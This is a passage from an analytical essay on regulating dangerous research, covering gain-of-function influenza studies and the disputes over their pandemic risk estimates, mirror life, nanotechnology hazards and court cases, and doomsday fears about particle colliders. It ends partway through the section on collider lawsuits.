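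The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, wanted both papers published without the details someone would need to repeat the work. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* reports that the board wanted this because it thought the possible harm from full publication outweighed the benefit. The board changed its mind after seeing revised versions, and both papers appeared in 2012. Meanwhile, 39 influenza researchers had agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* records that they extended this voluntary moratorium and ended it after a year.

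In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US government paused new funding for projects likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. It also asked researchers who already had funding for such work to pause it voluntarily. About 18 NIH projects may have met the definition. Vaccine development and the monitoring of natural outbreaks continued.

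### Lipsitch and Inglesby against Fouchier

That December, an epidemiologist and a health-security specialist who supported the pause published a rough estimate of the danger in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014). US laboratories handling dangerous pathogens had reported four infections at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level, over 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% a year. Government laboratories that counted hours had three infections in 634,500 hours, or about 1% per full-time worker-year. Modeled estimates of the chance that one infected worker would start an uncontrolled outbreak ranged from 5% to 60%. Multiplying the infection rates by this range gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year, or 0.05% to 0.6% per worker-year.

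They then assumed that a pandemic would infect 24% to 38% of seven billion people and kill between 1% and 60% of those infected. They estimated 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths, but the low end looks like a mistake, since their lowest assumptions give about 17 million. They put the expected toll at between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year.

Fouchier replied in January 2015, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, with a risk calculation for his own laboratory. He pointed out that none of the infections in the US reports involved a virus, so he started from less than one infection in 70,000 worker-years. He then lowered this estimate for each safeguard. The last column of the table compares his assumptions with the 1% rate for government laboratories.

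| Step | Fouchier's assumption | Factor by which it lowers the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded infections | Under 0.0014% per worker-year, not 1% | 700 |
| Airtight cabinets, training, working in pairs | "At least a factor of 10" | 10 |
| Vaccinated staff | Vaccine prevents 65% of infections | 3 |
| Antiviral drugs after exposure | Drugs prevent 80% of infections | 5 |
| Infected worker sheds less virus | Vaccine and drugs reduce shedding 100-fold | 100 |
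| Quarantine | One contact or none, not about 100 | 100 |
| Virus adapted to ferrets | Spreads half as well in people | 2 |
| **All steps together** | **0.25 to 3 in a trillion per worker-year** | **About 2 billion** |

For a laboratory with ten workers, Fouchier expected an infection to spread to others less than once every 33 billion years. The estimates per laboratory are closer together but still differ by a factor of about 40 million.

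Lipsitch and Inglesby, in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, disputed nearly every step of Fouchier's calculation. He had excluded bacterial infections from his count but kept bacteriology laboratories in the denominator. Zero infections in 70,000 worker-years is also compatible with a true rate of up to three in 70,000, and many people authorized to enter a laboratory spend little time there. Some of the recorded infections were in workers already vaccinated, so lowering the estimate further for vaccination counts its benefit twice. They put the reduction in shedding at five- to eightfold and called the factor of 10 for safeguards arbitrary.

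Their best objection is that the safeguards can fail together. Drugs and quarantine work only if somebody notices the exposure. In three CDC incidents in 2014, staff sent dangerous material to other laboratories because they thought it was harmless. If 5% of exposures go unnoticed, drugs and quarantine together can reduce the risk at most 20-fold, even if they always work when an exposure is noticed. Fouchier multiplied their effects and got a reduction of at least 500-fold.

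Fouchier (2015) later conceded, in *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time”*, that the factor of 10 was an assumption that needed more analysis, that vaccines were not readily available for some strains, and that safety equipment could not stop someone from stealing a virus. He still thought his critics had ignored his laboratory's precautions. This is fair, because the historical average probably overstates the risk in a laboratory like his. But granting him both the factor of 10 and the full factor of 20 only lowers the original estimate to between 1 in 2 million and 1 in 200,000 per laboratory-year. With 17 million to 1.4 billion deaths at stake, the expected toll is roughly 8 to 7,000 lives per laboratory each year.

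Anyone using a figure as low as Fouchier's also has to allow for argument error, the chance that the reasoning behind it is flawed. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that his calculation is badly wrong and the true risk is 0.01% a year. That possibility alone adds a risk of 1 in 10 million a year, thousands of times his estimate.

Fouchier questioned whether a ferret virus would spread well in people. If ferret results are a poor guide to human transmission, his experiments are less dangerous but also less useful for predicting pandemics. CDC scientists had used mutations from such studies to decide which outbreaks to investigate, but Lipsitch and Inglesby found no evidence that this had improved decisions. They also argued that the benefits should be compared with what the same money could achieve in safer influenza research.

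Fouchier's final argument was that nature is far more likely than a laboratory to produce the next pandemic, since one has occurred about every 30 years. But the experiments are worthwhile only if they reduce the natural risk by more than they add. If six laboratories each carried the original risk of 0.01% to 0.1% a year, the research would have to prevent about 2% to 18% of natural pandemics to break even, assuming natural and laboratory pandemics were equally deadly. On the lower estimates above, it would have to prevent less than 0.1%.

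### From case-by-case review to a funding ban

The government commissioned an independent assessment from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. Casagrande (2016), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, presented the results of the eight-month study to the NSABB in January 2016. His team compared modified viruses with the natural ones that laboratories already handled. This was a sensible way to work with poor data, because much of the uncertainty about human error affects both sides equally. But regulators cannot judge from a comparison alone whether the total risk is acceptable. Outsiders also had little time to check the work. Klotz (2015), in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*, complained that he had less than a month to review a thousand pages, and he examined only the chapter on accidents.

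The NSABB advised lifting the pause once a review system was in place, and the government did so in December 2017, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. Under the new framework, officials reviewed proposals to fund work that would enhance a pathogen likely to be highly virulent and capable of uncontrollable spread. Natural strains were exempt. In *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020) wanted the reviews made public before the work began.

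A policy issued in 2024 combined this framework with the separate rules on research that others could misuse. It was due to start on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, but did not take effect as planned. President Trump ordered a replacement on 5 May. His order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), also called for suspending federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" and allowed 120 days to write the new policy.

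The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July, more than ten months late. It bans federal funding for research with a substantial risk of any of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible or more resistant to treatment, if that outcome could have "significant negative societal consequences". Research that might fall under the ban needs a favourable review by a single independent body before an agency can fund it. A scientist who unexpectedly gets a dangerous result must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. An institution that violates the policy can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Agencies had until mid-November to issue guidance, and institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own reviews.

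The policy covers any harmful biological agent, where earlier rules relied on lists. This covers dangers that nobody thought to list, but makes it harder to know what is banned. A footnote adds that the potential benefit of research towards medicines and vaccines "should be weighed" against the harm, which is hard to reconcile with an outright prohibition. Lipsitch thinks the policy could prove either too lax or too strict, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site. The same report mentions 40 projects suspended since 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Some of these suspensions were probably unnecessary. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, an officer of the American Society for Microbiology argues for spending on safer facilities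 and training instead of prohibition.

The ban does not cover private laboratories that take no federal money, and neither did the NIH guidelines of 1976. The government says that stopping these laboratories' work would require new legislation.

### Mirror life

The 2026 policy also bans funding for the creation of "mirror organisms". Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. Life on Earth mostly uses one form of each, with left-handed amino acids in its proteins and right-handed sugars in its DNA. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms. No such organism exists, but chemists already make mirror-image molecules, which could lead to better medicines (Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*).

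In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning about mirror bacteria in *Science*. Immune systems identify microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to respond to mirror bacteria. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack them. The group feared lethal infections in people, animals and plants, with no way to remove the bacteria once they had spread. It recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless strong evidence emerged that they would be safe, and that funders refuse to support efforts to create them. It did not ask chemists to stop making mirror-image molecules.

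Some of the signatories could have pursued the goal themselves. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up. John Glass, of the J. Craig Venter Institute, said in 2025 that "pretty much everyone agrees" on avoiding mirror life. Scientists discussed the risks in Paris and Manchester that year, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium. But Huxiu reported that no government had passed a law against mirror life as of September 2026.

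Some scientists think a ban is premature. They argue that a mirror cell is far beyond present abilities, that it might starve because the food around it would have the wrong handedness, and that restrictions could spread to useful chemistry. The food objection is serious because a mirror cell would have to feed itself to cause the feared harm. The signatories had considered this and thought that enough usable food probably existed. The distance from a working cell is a weaker objection, since it makes the precaution less urgent but also less burdensome.

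Giving up mirror life meant losing very little, because nobody had built a mirror organism, no company sold a product that needed one, and few careers depended on creating one. Most of the expected medical benefits come from mirror molecules, which chemists can make without a living cell. In the earlier example, where the possible damage was 10,000, reducing the benefit from 100 to 1 lowers the probability that justifies restriction from about 1% to about 0.01%. Mirror life therefore meets Gardiner's condition that the decision-makers care little about what they give up. Research on pathogens does not meet it so easily, because laboratories already do this research and it could plausibly help prevent disease.

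More useful research would be lost if regulators also restricted the steps leading to a mirror cell. Ireland reports that scientists are finding it hard to agree on the step at which work should stop. Stopping early would block useful chemistry, while stopping late would leave little work for someone determined to make a mirror cell.

### Experiments too dangerous to run

Researchers cannot safely expose people to an engineered virus to learn whether it would cause a pandemic, or release mirror bacteria to learn whether they would overrun an ecosystem. Even a contained test requires making something that could escape. Lipsitch and Inglesby made a similar point about Fouchier's safeguards. Researchers learn whether a new strain is less lethal or responds to existing drugs only after making it, so they cannot count on either when deciding whether to proceed.

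The expected harm from such a test grows with the possible damage, while its benefit may not. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a technology is dangerous, and a test that would settle the question has a 1% chance of releasing it. If the technology is safe, society gains 100, so the test has an expected benefit of 99. If the possible damage is 10,000, the test adds an expected loss of 1 and is worth running. If the damage is 1,000,000, the expected loss is 100, slightly more than the benefit.

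Researchers can still test separate steps, as they did with recombinant DNA. They can study how immune cells respond to mirror-image molecules without making anything that reproduces. A weak response would support the fear, while a strong one would offer some reassurance, although a whole organism might behave differently. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reports on a possible way to detect mirror life, which could help enforce a ban but would not remove organisms that had already spread.

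Publication creates a second problem, because the details that let other scientists check a dangerous result may also let someone reproduce it. Under the 2026 policy, such an "information hazard" is one of the harms that can make research ineligible for funding. But secrecy makes safety claims hard to check. Fouchier said his laboratory had many security measures he could not describe, so readers had to rely on the inspectors who had seen them.

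Some of the missing evidence would be safe to collect and publish. Lipsitch and Inglesby had to use the wrong denominator for their accident rate because the number of laboratory-years at biosafety level 3 was not public. They asked the CDC to report accidents by safety level, and asked individual laboratories to disclose theirs. Better records would narrow the factor of 700 in the first row of the table without anyone having to make a new virus, though they would not show how deadly such a virus is.

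## Nanotechnology, from self-replicating machines to nanoparticle toxicity

Nanotechnology means making and using structures between about 1 and 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) across. A sheet of paper is about 100,000 nanometres thick. Most nanotechnology on sale today consists of very fine particles and coatings, but the field first became notorious for machines that nobody has built. In the 1980s, people feared that such machines might copy themselves and outgrow natural life, a fear later raised about mirror bacteria.

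### Assemblers and grey goo

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer Eric Drexler described assemblers, molecular machines that would build objects one molecule at a time. An assembler could also build another, and the two could then build two more. Drexler warned that tough replicators able to eat almost anything might escape, spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". This became known as the grey goo problem. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, trace the worry to a 1972 lecture by the physicist Freeman Dyson.

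The fear reached a wide public in April 2000, when Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published an essay in *Wired* magazine. He argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics were more dangerous than earlier technologies because their products might copy themselves, and that people should give up some lines of research. Hughes (2007) writes in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* that the essay introduced many watchdog groups to dangers that futurists had discussed for decades.

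*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* argues that giving up the research would make the world more dangerous, because a ban would fail and would mainly slow the responsible groups working on defences. The claim that a ban would fail looks too strong. Few people could have broken the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA, and in 2000 nobody could build an assembler. But Joy, unlike Berg's group, set no date or test for resuming the research.

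### Freitas's limits

Robert Freitas, a research scientist at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, answered Joy with calculations in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000). "Ecophagy" means eating the environment. He assumed a replicator of about 70 million atoms that could copy itself in 100 seconds. Living things contain about 1.1 trillion tonnes of carbon. Starting from one replicator, the number of replicators would have to double about 110 times to turn all of that carbon into machines. If nothing slowed the process, this would take two or three hours.

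Freitas then considered what could slow the replicators. Drifting on the wind at 10 metres per second, they would need about a month to cover the Earth from one starting point, but only about 40 minutes from a million evenly spaced ones, so distance would not stop an attacker who spread them widely beforehand. Some designs would run short of sulphur, which could make each copy take up to 41 times as long.

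The most important limit is heat. Freitas estimated that taking molecules apart and rebuilding them would waste about 100 megajoules of energy per kilogram of new machine. Just before the last doubling, half the biosphere would still be left, and converting it quickly would release enough heat to boil water and burn the replicators' food. The table gives his minimum times for that last doubling, using his main estimate of the waste heat and a much lower figure that Drexler thought possible in theory.

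| Global warming during the last doubling | At 100 megajoules per kg | At 0.1 megajoules per kg |
|---|---|---|
| **About 4°C** | 20 months | 14 hours |
| **About 19°C** | 4 months | 3 hours |
| **About 92°C, when water boils** | 12 days | 17 minutes |

On the main estimate, replicators that kept the warming to about 4°C would take about 20 months to consume the biosphere, and faster ones would be easier to detect. At the 19°C limit, heat would begin to slow them when they had consumed about 0.001% of the biosphere, and the remaining 17 or so doublings would take about seven months. Freitas concluded that people watching for such machines would have time to respond.

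This argument is useful because it replaces a story about "a matter of days" with quantities that other people can check. But as the table shows, the minimum time is proportional to the waste heat, which is an estimate for machines that nobody has designed. Freitas had some reason to think the low figure unrealistic, since photosynthesis, after billions of years of evolution, still uses about 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon it captures. That makes slow replicators more likely, but it doesn't rule out fast ones.

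Early detection also helps only if someone can stop the replicators, and the defences Freitas had in mind needed nanotechnology about as advanced as the replicators. Joy objected that such defences would be too dangerous to build.

Freitas thought an accident very unlikely, because building a machine that could digest every kind of living matter would take long and deliberate effort. In the near term he worried more about simple replicators that could live on one uniform material, such as tyre rubber or road asphalt. He still recommended an immediate international moratorium on building free-foraging replicators out of non-biological parts. His moratorium was much narrower than Joy's proposal and would have allowed nearly all nanotechnology research to continue.

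### Manufacturing without free-living replicators

In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, argued in the journal *Nanotechnology* that molecular manufacturing did not need the self-replicating machines Drexler had warned about. Their paper, *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, described a factory that might fit on a desk, in which tiny arms, fixed in place, would assemble products from purified chemicals, using power and instructions from outside. One factory could make the parts for another, so production could still grow exponentially, but no part of a factory could move about, find fuel and raw materials, or copy itself if it escaped.

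Adding those abilities would make the factory harder to design and worse at manufacturing. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), Drexler wrote that systems without self-replication were simpler and more efficient. He complained that talk of grey goo had distracted from serious issues such as strategic competition between countries.

The idea resembles the biological containment of the 1970s but is stronger in one respect. A weakened bacterium descends from an organism that could once live in the wild, while a factory arm has no such ancestor. Phoenix and Drexler still accepted that the laws of physics allow runaway replicators. They gave good reasons why a manufacturer would not build one by accident or for profit, but those reasons do not cover someone who wants a weapon. Critics found the same gap in the Asilomar rules.

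Some chemists thought the assembler at the center of the debate was impossible. Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued in 2001 that an assembler's "fingers" would be too fat to work in such a small space and too sticky to let go of the atoms they held. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers and that the molecular machinery in living cells already builds complex molecules. The example of cells shows that some kind of molecular assembly is possible, but it doesn't settle whether anyone could build a general-purpose assembler.

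### The 2004 report and the call for a moratorium

The ETC Group, a Canadian campaign organisation that had also opposed genetically modified crops, took up the issue soon after Joy's essay. Hughes writes that it demanded a moratorium on all nanotechnology research until the safety issues were settled. In its January 2003 report, *The Big Down*, the group asked governments for a narrower moratorium, on commercial production of new nanomaterials, while they assessed the effects on health, the environment and society.

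In June 2003 the British government asked the Royal Society (the national academy of sciences) and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology. Their report, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies: opportunities and uncertainties*, appeared in July 2004. It found no evidence that anyone would develop self-replicating nanomachines in the foreseeable future and dealt with grey goo in an annex. The main concern was free nanoparticles, which people might breathe in or swallow. A gram of particles 10 nanometres wide has a thousand times the surface area of a gram of particles 10 micrometres wide, so a familiar substance may become more reactive in nanoparticle form. Very small particles may also reach parts of the body that larger ones can't.

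The report made several recommendations:

- Regulators should treat a chemical in nanoparticle form as a new substance, even if they had already approved it in bulk.
- Factories and laboratories should handle manufactured nanoparticles as if they were hazardous and keep them out of waste as far as possible.
- Nobody should release free nanoparticles to clean up polluted soil or water until research showed that the benefits outweighed the risks.
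- A scientific committee should assess nanoparticle ingredients before companies put them in consumer products, and labels should list them.
- The government should fund a research centre on nanoparticle safety, at £5 million to £6 million a year for ten years.

These recommendations were precautions in the ordinary sense, since the evidence of harm was thin. They put much of the burden of proof on producers without stopping work in the field. The recommendation on research was probably the most useful, but little was done to follow it. In 2007 the government's own Council for Science and Technology found that Britain had spent only about £3 million on this kind of research in five years.

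No government adopted the ETC Group's moratorium. One difficulty was its breadth, because "nanomaterials" covers thousands of unrelated substances, many of them harmless, and a hazard in one is little evidence of a hazard in another. The British report also gave ministers a less drastic alternative. Governments were competing for the industry too. In December 2003 President George W. Bush signed a law authorising about $3.7 billion over four years for nanotechnology research. The campaigners were also outsiders, so they could not stop the research by pausing their own work, as Berg and his colleagues had in 1974. It is hard to tell how much each of these factors mattered, but even without the money at stake, it would have been difficult to defend such a broad halt to production with no agreed test for ending it.

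### Nanosilver at the threshold

Silver kills bacteria by releasing ions (charged atoms), and manufacturers put silver nanoparticles in clothing and plastics to prevent odours and stains. American law treats such products as pesticides, so the Environmental Protection Agency must register them before they can be sold. In November 2009 the agency's scientific advisers said that the ions seemed to behave the same whatever their source, but that nanoparticles might release them at a different rate and carry them into different tissues. They recommended assessing each product separately.

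In December 2011 the agency conditionally registered HeiQ's AGS-20, a nanosilver powder for textiles, which allowed the company to sell it while collecting missing safety data. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued. The Ninth Circuit's decision in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2013) depended on a short calculation.

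The agency began with a dose that had not harmed mice over 28 days, 0.5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. It then required a safety margin above 1,000, the product of three factors of ten: one for differences between mice and people, one for differences among people and one for the lack of data on nanosilver. A margin of 1,000 or less was a concern that required some further protection.

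The agency next estimated how much silver a three-year-old would absorb by wearing treated cloth and chewing on it. In the worst case, for cloth with a surface coating, the child would take in 0.00047 milligrams per kilogram a day by mouth and 0.000027 through the skin, which the agency rounded to a total of 0.00050. Dividing 0.5 by 0.00050 gives a margin of exactly 1,000, but the agency wrote that all its margins exceeded 1,000 and that there was no concern.

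NRDC's opening brief had missed this, and the judges raised it themselves. The agency's lawyers answered that the unrounded total was 0.000497, which gives a margin of 1,006. The judges replied that the data were not precise enough to support the extra digit and overturned that part of the decision. The lawyers also argued that the assumptions were so cautious that a margin near 1,000 was safe anyway. The court thought this was a fair practical point but legally irrelevant, because the agency had to follow its own rule.

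The difference between 1,000 and 1,006 has no medical meaning, since each factor of ten is a convention and the true factor might be 3 or 30. It still seems right to hold the agency to its own threshold, because a limit does not constrain a regulator who can waive it whenever a result equals it.

The agency added a factor of ten for toxicity because it had too little data, but it assumed no added exposure from other nanosilver products a child might touch, although it had too little data on those as well. The Ninth Circuit accepted that assumption because no data showed that the other products were chemically similar. The Center for Food Safety's *Court Strikes Down Federal Approval of New Nanotech-Pesticide* reports more than 400 nanosilver products on the market, so the assumption may have mattered more than the rounding.

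The court also held that NRDC had standing, which requires a plaintiff to show a concrete injury. A "credible threat" that its members' children would be exposed was enough, since parents cannot find out how a manufacturer treated the carpet at a nursery or the seats on a school bus.

In May 2015 the agency conditionally registered NSPW, a nanosilver preservative for plastics and textiles, which required it to show that using NSPW was in the public interest. It reasoned that NSPW used less silver than older products and released less of it, and so had the "potential" to reduce the silver reaching the environment. In a second case, *Natural Resources Defense Council v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (2017), the Ninth Circuit accepted both comparisons. It also accepted the agency's view that the nanosilver in plastics would have to be at least 5 times as toxic as ordinary silver to cause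 concern.

But they cancelled the whole registration, because the agency had no evidence that manufacturers would switch from the older products instead of adding silver to things that had never contained it. If NSPW uses a tenth as much silver, each product that switches saves nine times as much as each new use adds, so the total falls if there are fewer than nine new uses for each switch. The agency might well have been able to show this, and the judges suggested that sales of AGS-20 could have provided some of the evidence. The unsupported claim was about a benefit, and regulators often examine benefits less closely than dangers.

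### Titanium dioxide in food and in the air

Titanium dioxide is a white pigment used in paint, medicines and, as the additive E171, sweets and sauces. Up to half of the particles in E171 are nanoparticles. In 2016 EFSA, the EU's food safety agency, found no concern that the additive damaged genes. It reversed this view in May 2021, as the National Law Review reports. The body absorbs little titanium dioxide, but what it absorbs can build up. According to ChemistryViews' *Titanium Dioxide No Longer Considered Safe as a Food Additive*, the agency's experts found that the particles could break DNA strands and damage chromosomes, but did not find that the particles caused gene mutations.

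EFSA's *Titanium dioxide* explains that the agency's experts no longer considered the food additive safe because they could not rule out genetic damage. They could not identify a dose or particle size below which the damage would not occur, and they had no suitable study of whether the nanoparticles cause cancer. The EU banned the additive from food in 2022.

Other regulators looked at much the same evidence and left the additive on the market. Health Canada and the food regulator for Australia and New Zealand both reported in 2022 that they had found no convincing evidence of a danger in food, and an expert committee of two United Nations agencies agreed in 2023. The United States allows titanium dioxide to make up as much as 1% of a food's weight. Much of the disagreement is about which experiments count. EFSA gave weight to tests on nanoparticles that researchers had separated before use,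 while Health Canada relied more on studies in which animals ate the food-grade powder, whose particles clump together. Those animals did not develop cancer even at high doses. *EFSA updated scientific opinion on Titanium dioxide (E171)*, from IFST, a British professional body for food scientists, states that there is no evidence of harm and that the concern is that the clumps might break up once swallowed.

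Both positions are reasonable answers to different questions. EFSA asked whether the evidence established safety, while the others mostly asked whether it established harm. European law puts the burden of proof for food additives on the producer, and the laboratory findings on DNA made the risk more than purely hypothetical, which is the minimum that *Pfizer* requires. Consumers also lost very little from the ban, because E171 only makes food whiter or brighter. The EU left the same substance in medicines for the time being, since replacing it in thousands of products might have caused shortages. Treating food and medicines differently makes sense when the drawbacks of a ban are weighed along with the hazard.

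In a separate dispute over dust, a French agency proposed in 2016 that the EU classify titanium dioxide as a cause of cancer when inhaled. The risk committee of the European Chemicals Agency supported a weaker classification, "suspected" of causing cancer, and in 2019 the Commission adopted it for powders containing at least 1% particles no wider than 10 micrometres. Manufacturers and users sued, and in November 2022 the General Court, the EU's lower court, annulled the classification.

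The argument was about a study in which rats inhaled titanium dioxide dust and developed tumours. If the dust had simply overwhelmed the rats' lungs, the tumours would be little evidence of a danger specific to titanium dioxide. To check, the committee estimated the dust's volume from the density of single particles. But the particles clump together with gaps between them. If the clumps are half empty, the dust takes up twice the volume the committee estimated and may have overloaded the lungs.

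On 1 August 2025 the Court of Justice dismissed the appeals of France and the Commission. *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification of titanium* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025) explains that the lower court had gone too far by deciding for itself which density was appropriate, a scientific question. The annulment still stood because the committee had failed to consider all the relevant factors. The judges did not find the dust harmless, and the food ban, which rests on a different law and different evidence, remains in place. The campaign group foodwatch presented the ruling as part of a continuing battle between industry and public health. That may describe the lawsuit, but the committee did make a mistake, and the same kind of review had helped environmental groups in the nanosilver cases.

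### Sound priorities or a deferred question

Regulators thus spent two decades on issues such as rounding errors, toddlers' chewing and the density of dust, and almost no time on grey goo. On a favourable reading, they had their priorities right. People were already swallowing and inhaling nanoparticles, researchers could test the particles on animals, and the results could change a decision. Nobody could test an assembler because none existed. More funding for the study of replicators would mostly have produced more calculations like Freitas's. A ban on all nanotechnology would have stopped useful work on materials unrelated to replicators.

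The less favourable reading is that regulators answered the easier question of nanoparticle safety and left the original one, about self-replicating machines, open. The New Atlantis' *Nanoethics as a Discipline?* calls nanoparticle safety "low-hanging fruit", because environmentalists, consumer groups and businesses all had reasons to want it studied. The resulting rules would be little help against a replicator. A margin of exposure compares a harmless dose with an expected one, and something that multiplies has no fixed dose, as the judges in *Heckler* saw with the frost bacteria. Freitas's limits depend on an assumed amount of waste heat, and Phoenix and Drexler showed only that manufacturers don't need free-living replicators.

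The first reading seems right about where the money and attention should have gone. The second is right that governments never said what would make them reconsider, such as the first machine able to copy itself from materials found in nature. Freitas's narrow moratorium could have served that purpose with almost no disruption, because nobody was building such machines and no useful product depended on them, but no government adopted it.

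## Particle colliders and lawsuits over the end of the world

Governments could put off deciding what to do about self-replicating nanomachines because nobody had built one. Decisions about particle colliders were more urgent because physicists had built them and were about to switch them on. Some critics feared that the collisions would destroy the Earth and asked courts in several countries to stop the experiments.

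A collider drives two beams of particles together at close to the speed of light so that physicists can study the debris. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, began smashing heavy atomic nuclei together in 2000. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a 27-kilometre ring under the border between France and Switzerland, mainly collides protons. It belongs to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, which first switched it on in September 2008.

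### Strangelets and black holes

The particles in atomic nuclei are made of two types of quark, up and down. Strange matter would also contain a third type, the strange quark, and some physicists have suggested that it might be more stable than ordinary matter. If a collision made a negatively charged strangelet, a small lump of strange matter, it might attract nuclei and convert them to strange matter until the whole planet had become a ball about 100 metres across. The other fear was that a collider could make a black hole, an object whose gravity is so strong that not even light escapes. Any such black hole would be far smaller than an atom, but it might settle inside the Earth and slowly grow.

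*Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (Kapusta, 2008) describes a committee that met in California in January 1978 to consider whether an accelerator at Berkeley could create super-dense matter that would swallow the Earth. After a day and a half, the members agreed that it could not. Their reasoning filled about a page and included two arguments that physicists would use again. A positively charged lump of this matter would repel other nuclei and so could not grow, and particles from space had struck the Moon at similar energies for billions of years without destroying it.

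### Three safety arguments in nine years

In July 1999 *Scientific American* printed a letter from a reader, Walter Wagner, who asked whether RHIC might make a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it would not, but called strangelets a "speculative but quite respectable possibility", though he thought a disaster implausible. Newspapers covered the story, and Brookhaven's director asked Wilczek and three other physicists for a report. They dismissed the danger from strangelets and wrote that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole.

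The legal scholar Eric Johnson explains in *The Black Hole Case* (2009) that the report's assurance about black holes assumed that space has three dimensions. In 2001 two teams of theorists showed that if space also has very small extra dimensions, gravity could be much stronger at short distances, and the LHC might make up to one black hole a second.

A CERN study group accepted in 2003 that the LHC would produce black holes if the new theory was right, and relied on Hawking radiation to argue that they would be harmless. Stephen Hawking had calculated in 1974 that black holes lose mass by radiating energy. Small ones are hotter and radiate faster, so one from a collider should vanish almost at once. But nobody had observed this radiation, and in 2004 William Unruh, a pioneer of the theory behind it, wrote with a colleague that its existence "remains an open question". Unruh later said that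 critics of the LHC had missed his point, because physics would have to be very strange for black holes not to evaporate.

In 2008 Steven Giddings, who had co-written one of the 2001 papers, and Michelangelo Mangano of CERN worked out what would happen if black holes did not evaporate. The answer depends on the number of dimensions, counting time as one. With more than eight, a black hole would need many billions of years to become dangerous. With seven, it would need at least six billion, by which time the Sun will probably have engulfed the Earth. With five, it might need only 300,000 years. Giddings and Mangano did not find the five-dimensional result reassuring, so they looked for astronomical evidence.

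### What the stars can show

Cosmic rays are fast particles from space that strike planets and stars, sometimes with more energy than any collider can produce. If such collisions could make something that destroys planets, the Earth and the Moon should be gone. CERN's safety group estimated in 2008 that cosmic rays had already caused the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes of collisions on the Earth. Researchers can learn from this natural experiment without taking any new risk, which is a great advantage over the tests of dangerous viruses.

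Earth's survival of cosmic-ray collisions is not enough to show that colliders are safe. A cosmic ray hits a nearly stationary target, so any black hole it creates would keep moving very fast and might pass straight through the Earth. Protons that collide head-on in the LHC largely cancel each other's momentum, so a black hole made there could stay. Giddings and Mangano therefore looked for objects dense enough to stop even a fast black hole. Neutron stars are dense enough, but their magnetic fields can slow incoming cosmic rays until the collisions are weaker than the LHC's. White dwarfs, the dense remnants of ordinary stars, worked better, and the two physicists found eight with a suitable mass, age and magnetic field. Any black hole able to destroy the Earth quickly should have destroyed these stars long ago.

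Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out another gap in 2005. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so they would see the Earth intact whether planets are safe or nearly all of them perish. After correcting for this, they put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion a year. The evidence from white dwarfs mostly avoids this problem, because people could still exist to notice if other stars were missing.

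The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga argued in August 2008 that some risk remained. He said that on one model a black hole could devastate the Earth but not a white dwarf, and very small black holes might pass right through the stars. Giddings and Mangano replied within three weeks that he had applied a formula inconsistently, but they did not answer his point about size. Roberto Casadio and Benjamin Harms, who had developed the model Plaga used, later co-wrote a paper arguing that the LHC posed no danger.

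The LHC's safe operation so far is weaker evidence against catastrophe than the survival of the stars, because nobody would yet notice a black hole that needed 300,000 years to grow. The collider began running at close to full energy in 2015. The critic Otto Rössler had calculated that the world might end about five years after full-energy collisions started, and that date has passed.

### The lawsuits

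Wagner sued over RHIC in California in 1999 and in New York in 2000. Cartlidge (2010), in *Law and the end of the world*, reports that the first suit failed because a Californian court had no jurisdiction over a laboratory in New York, and the second because the first was still active.

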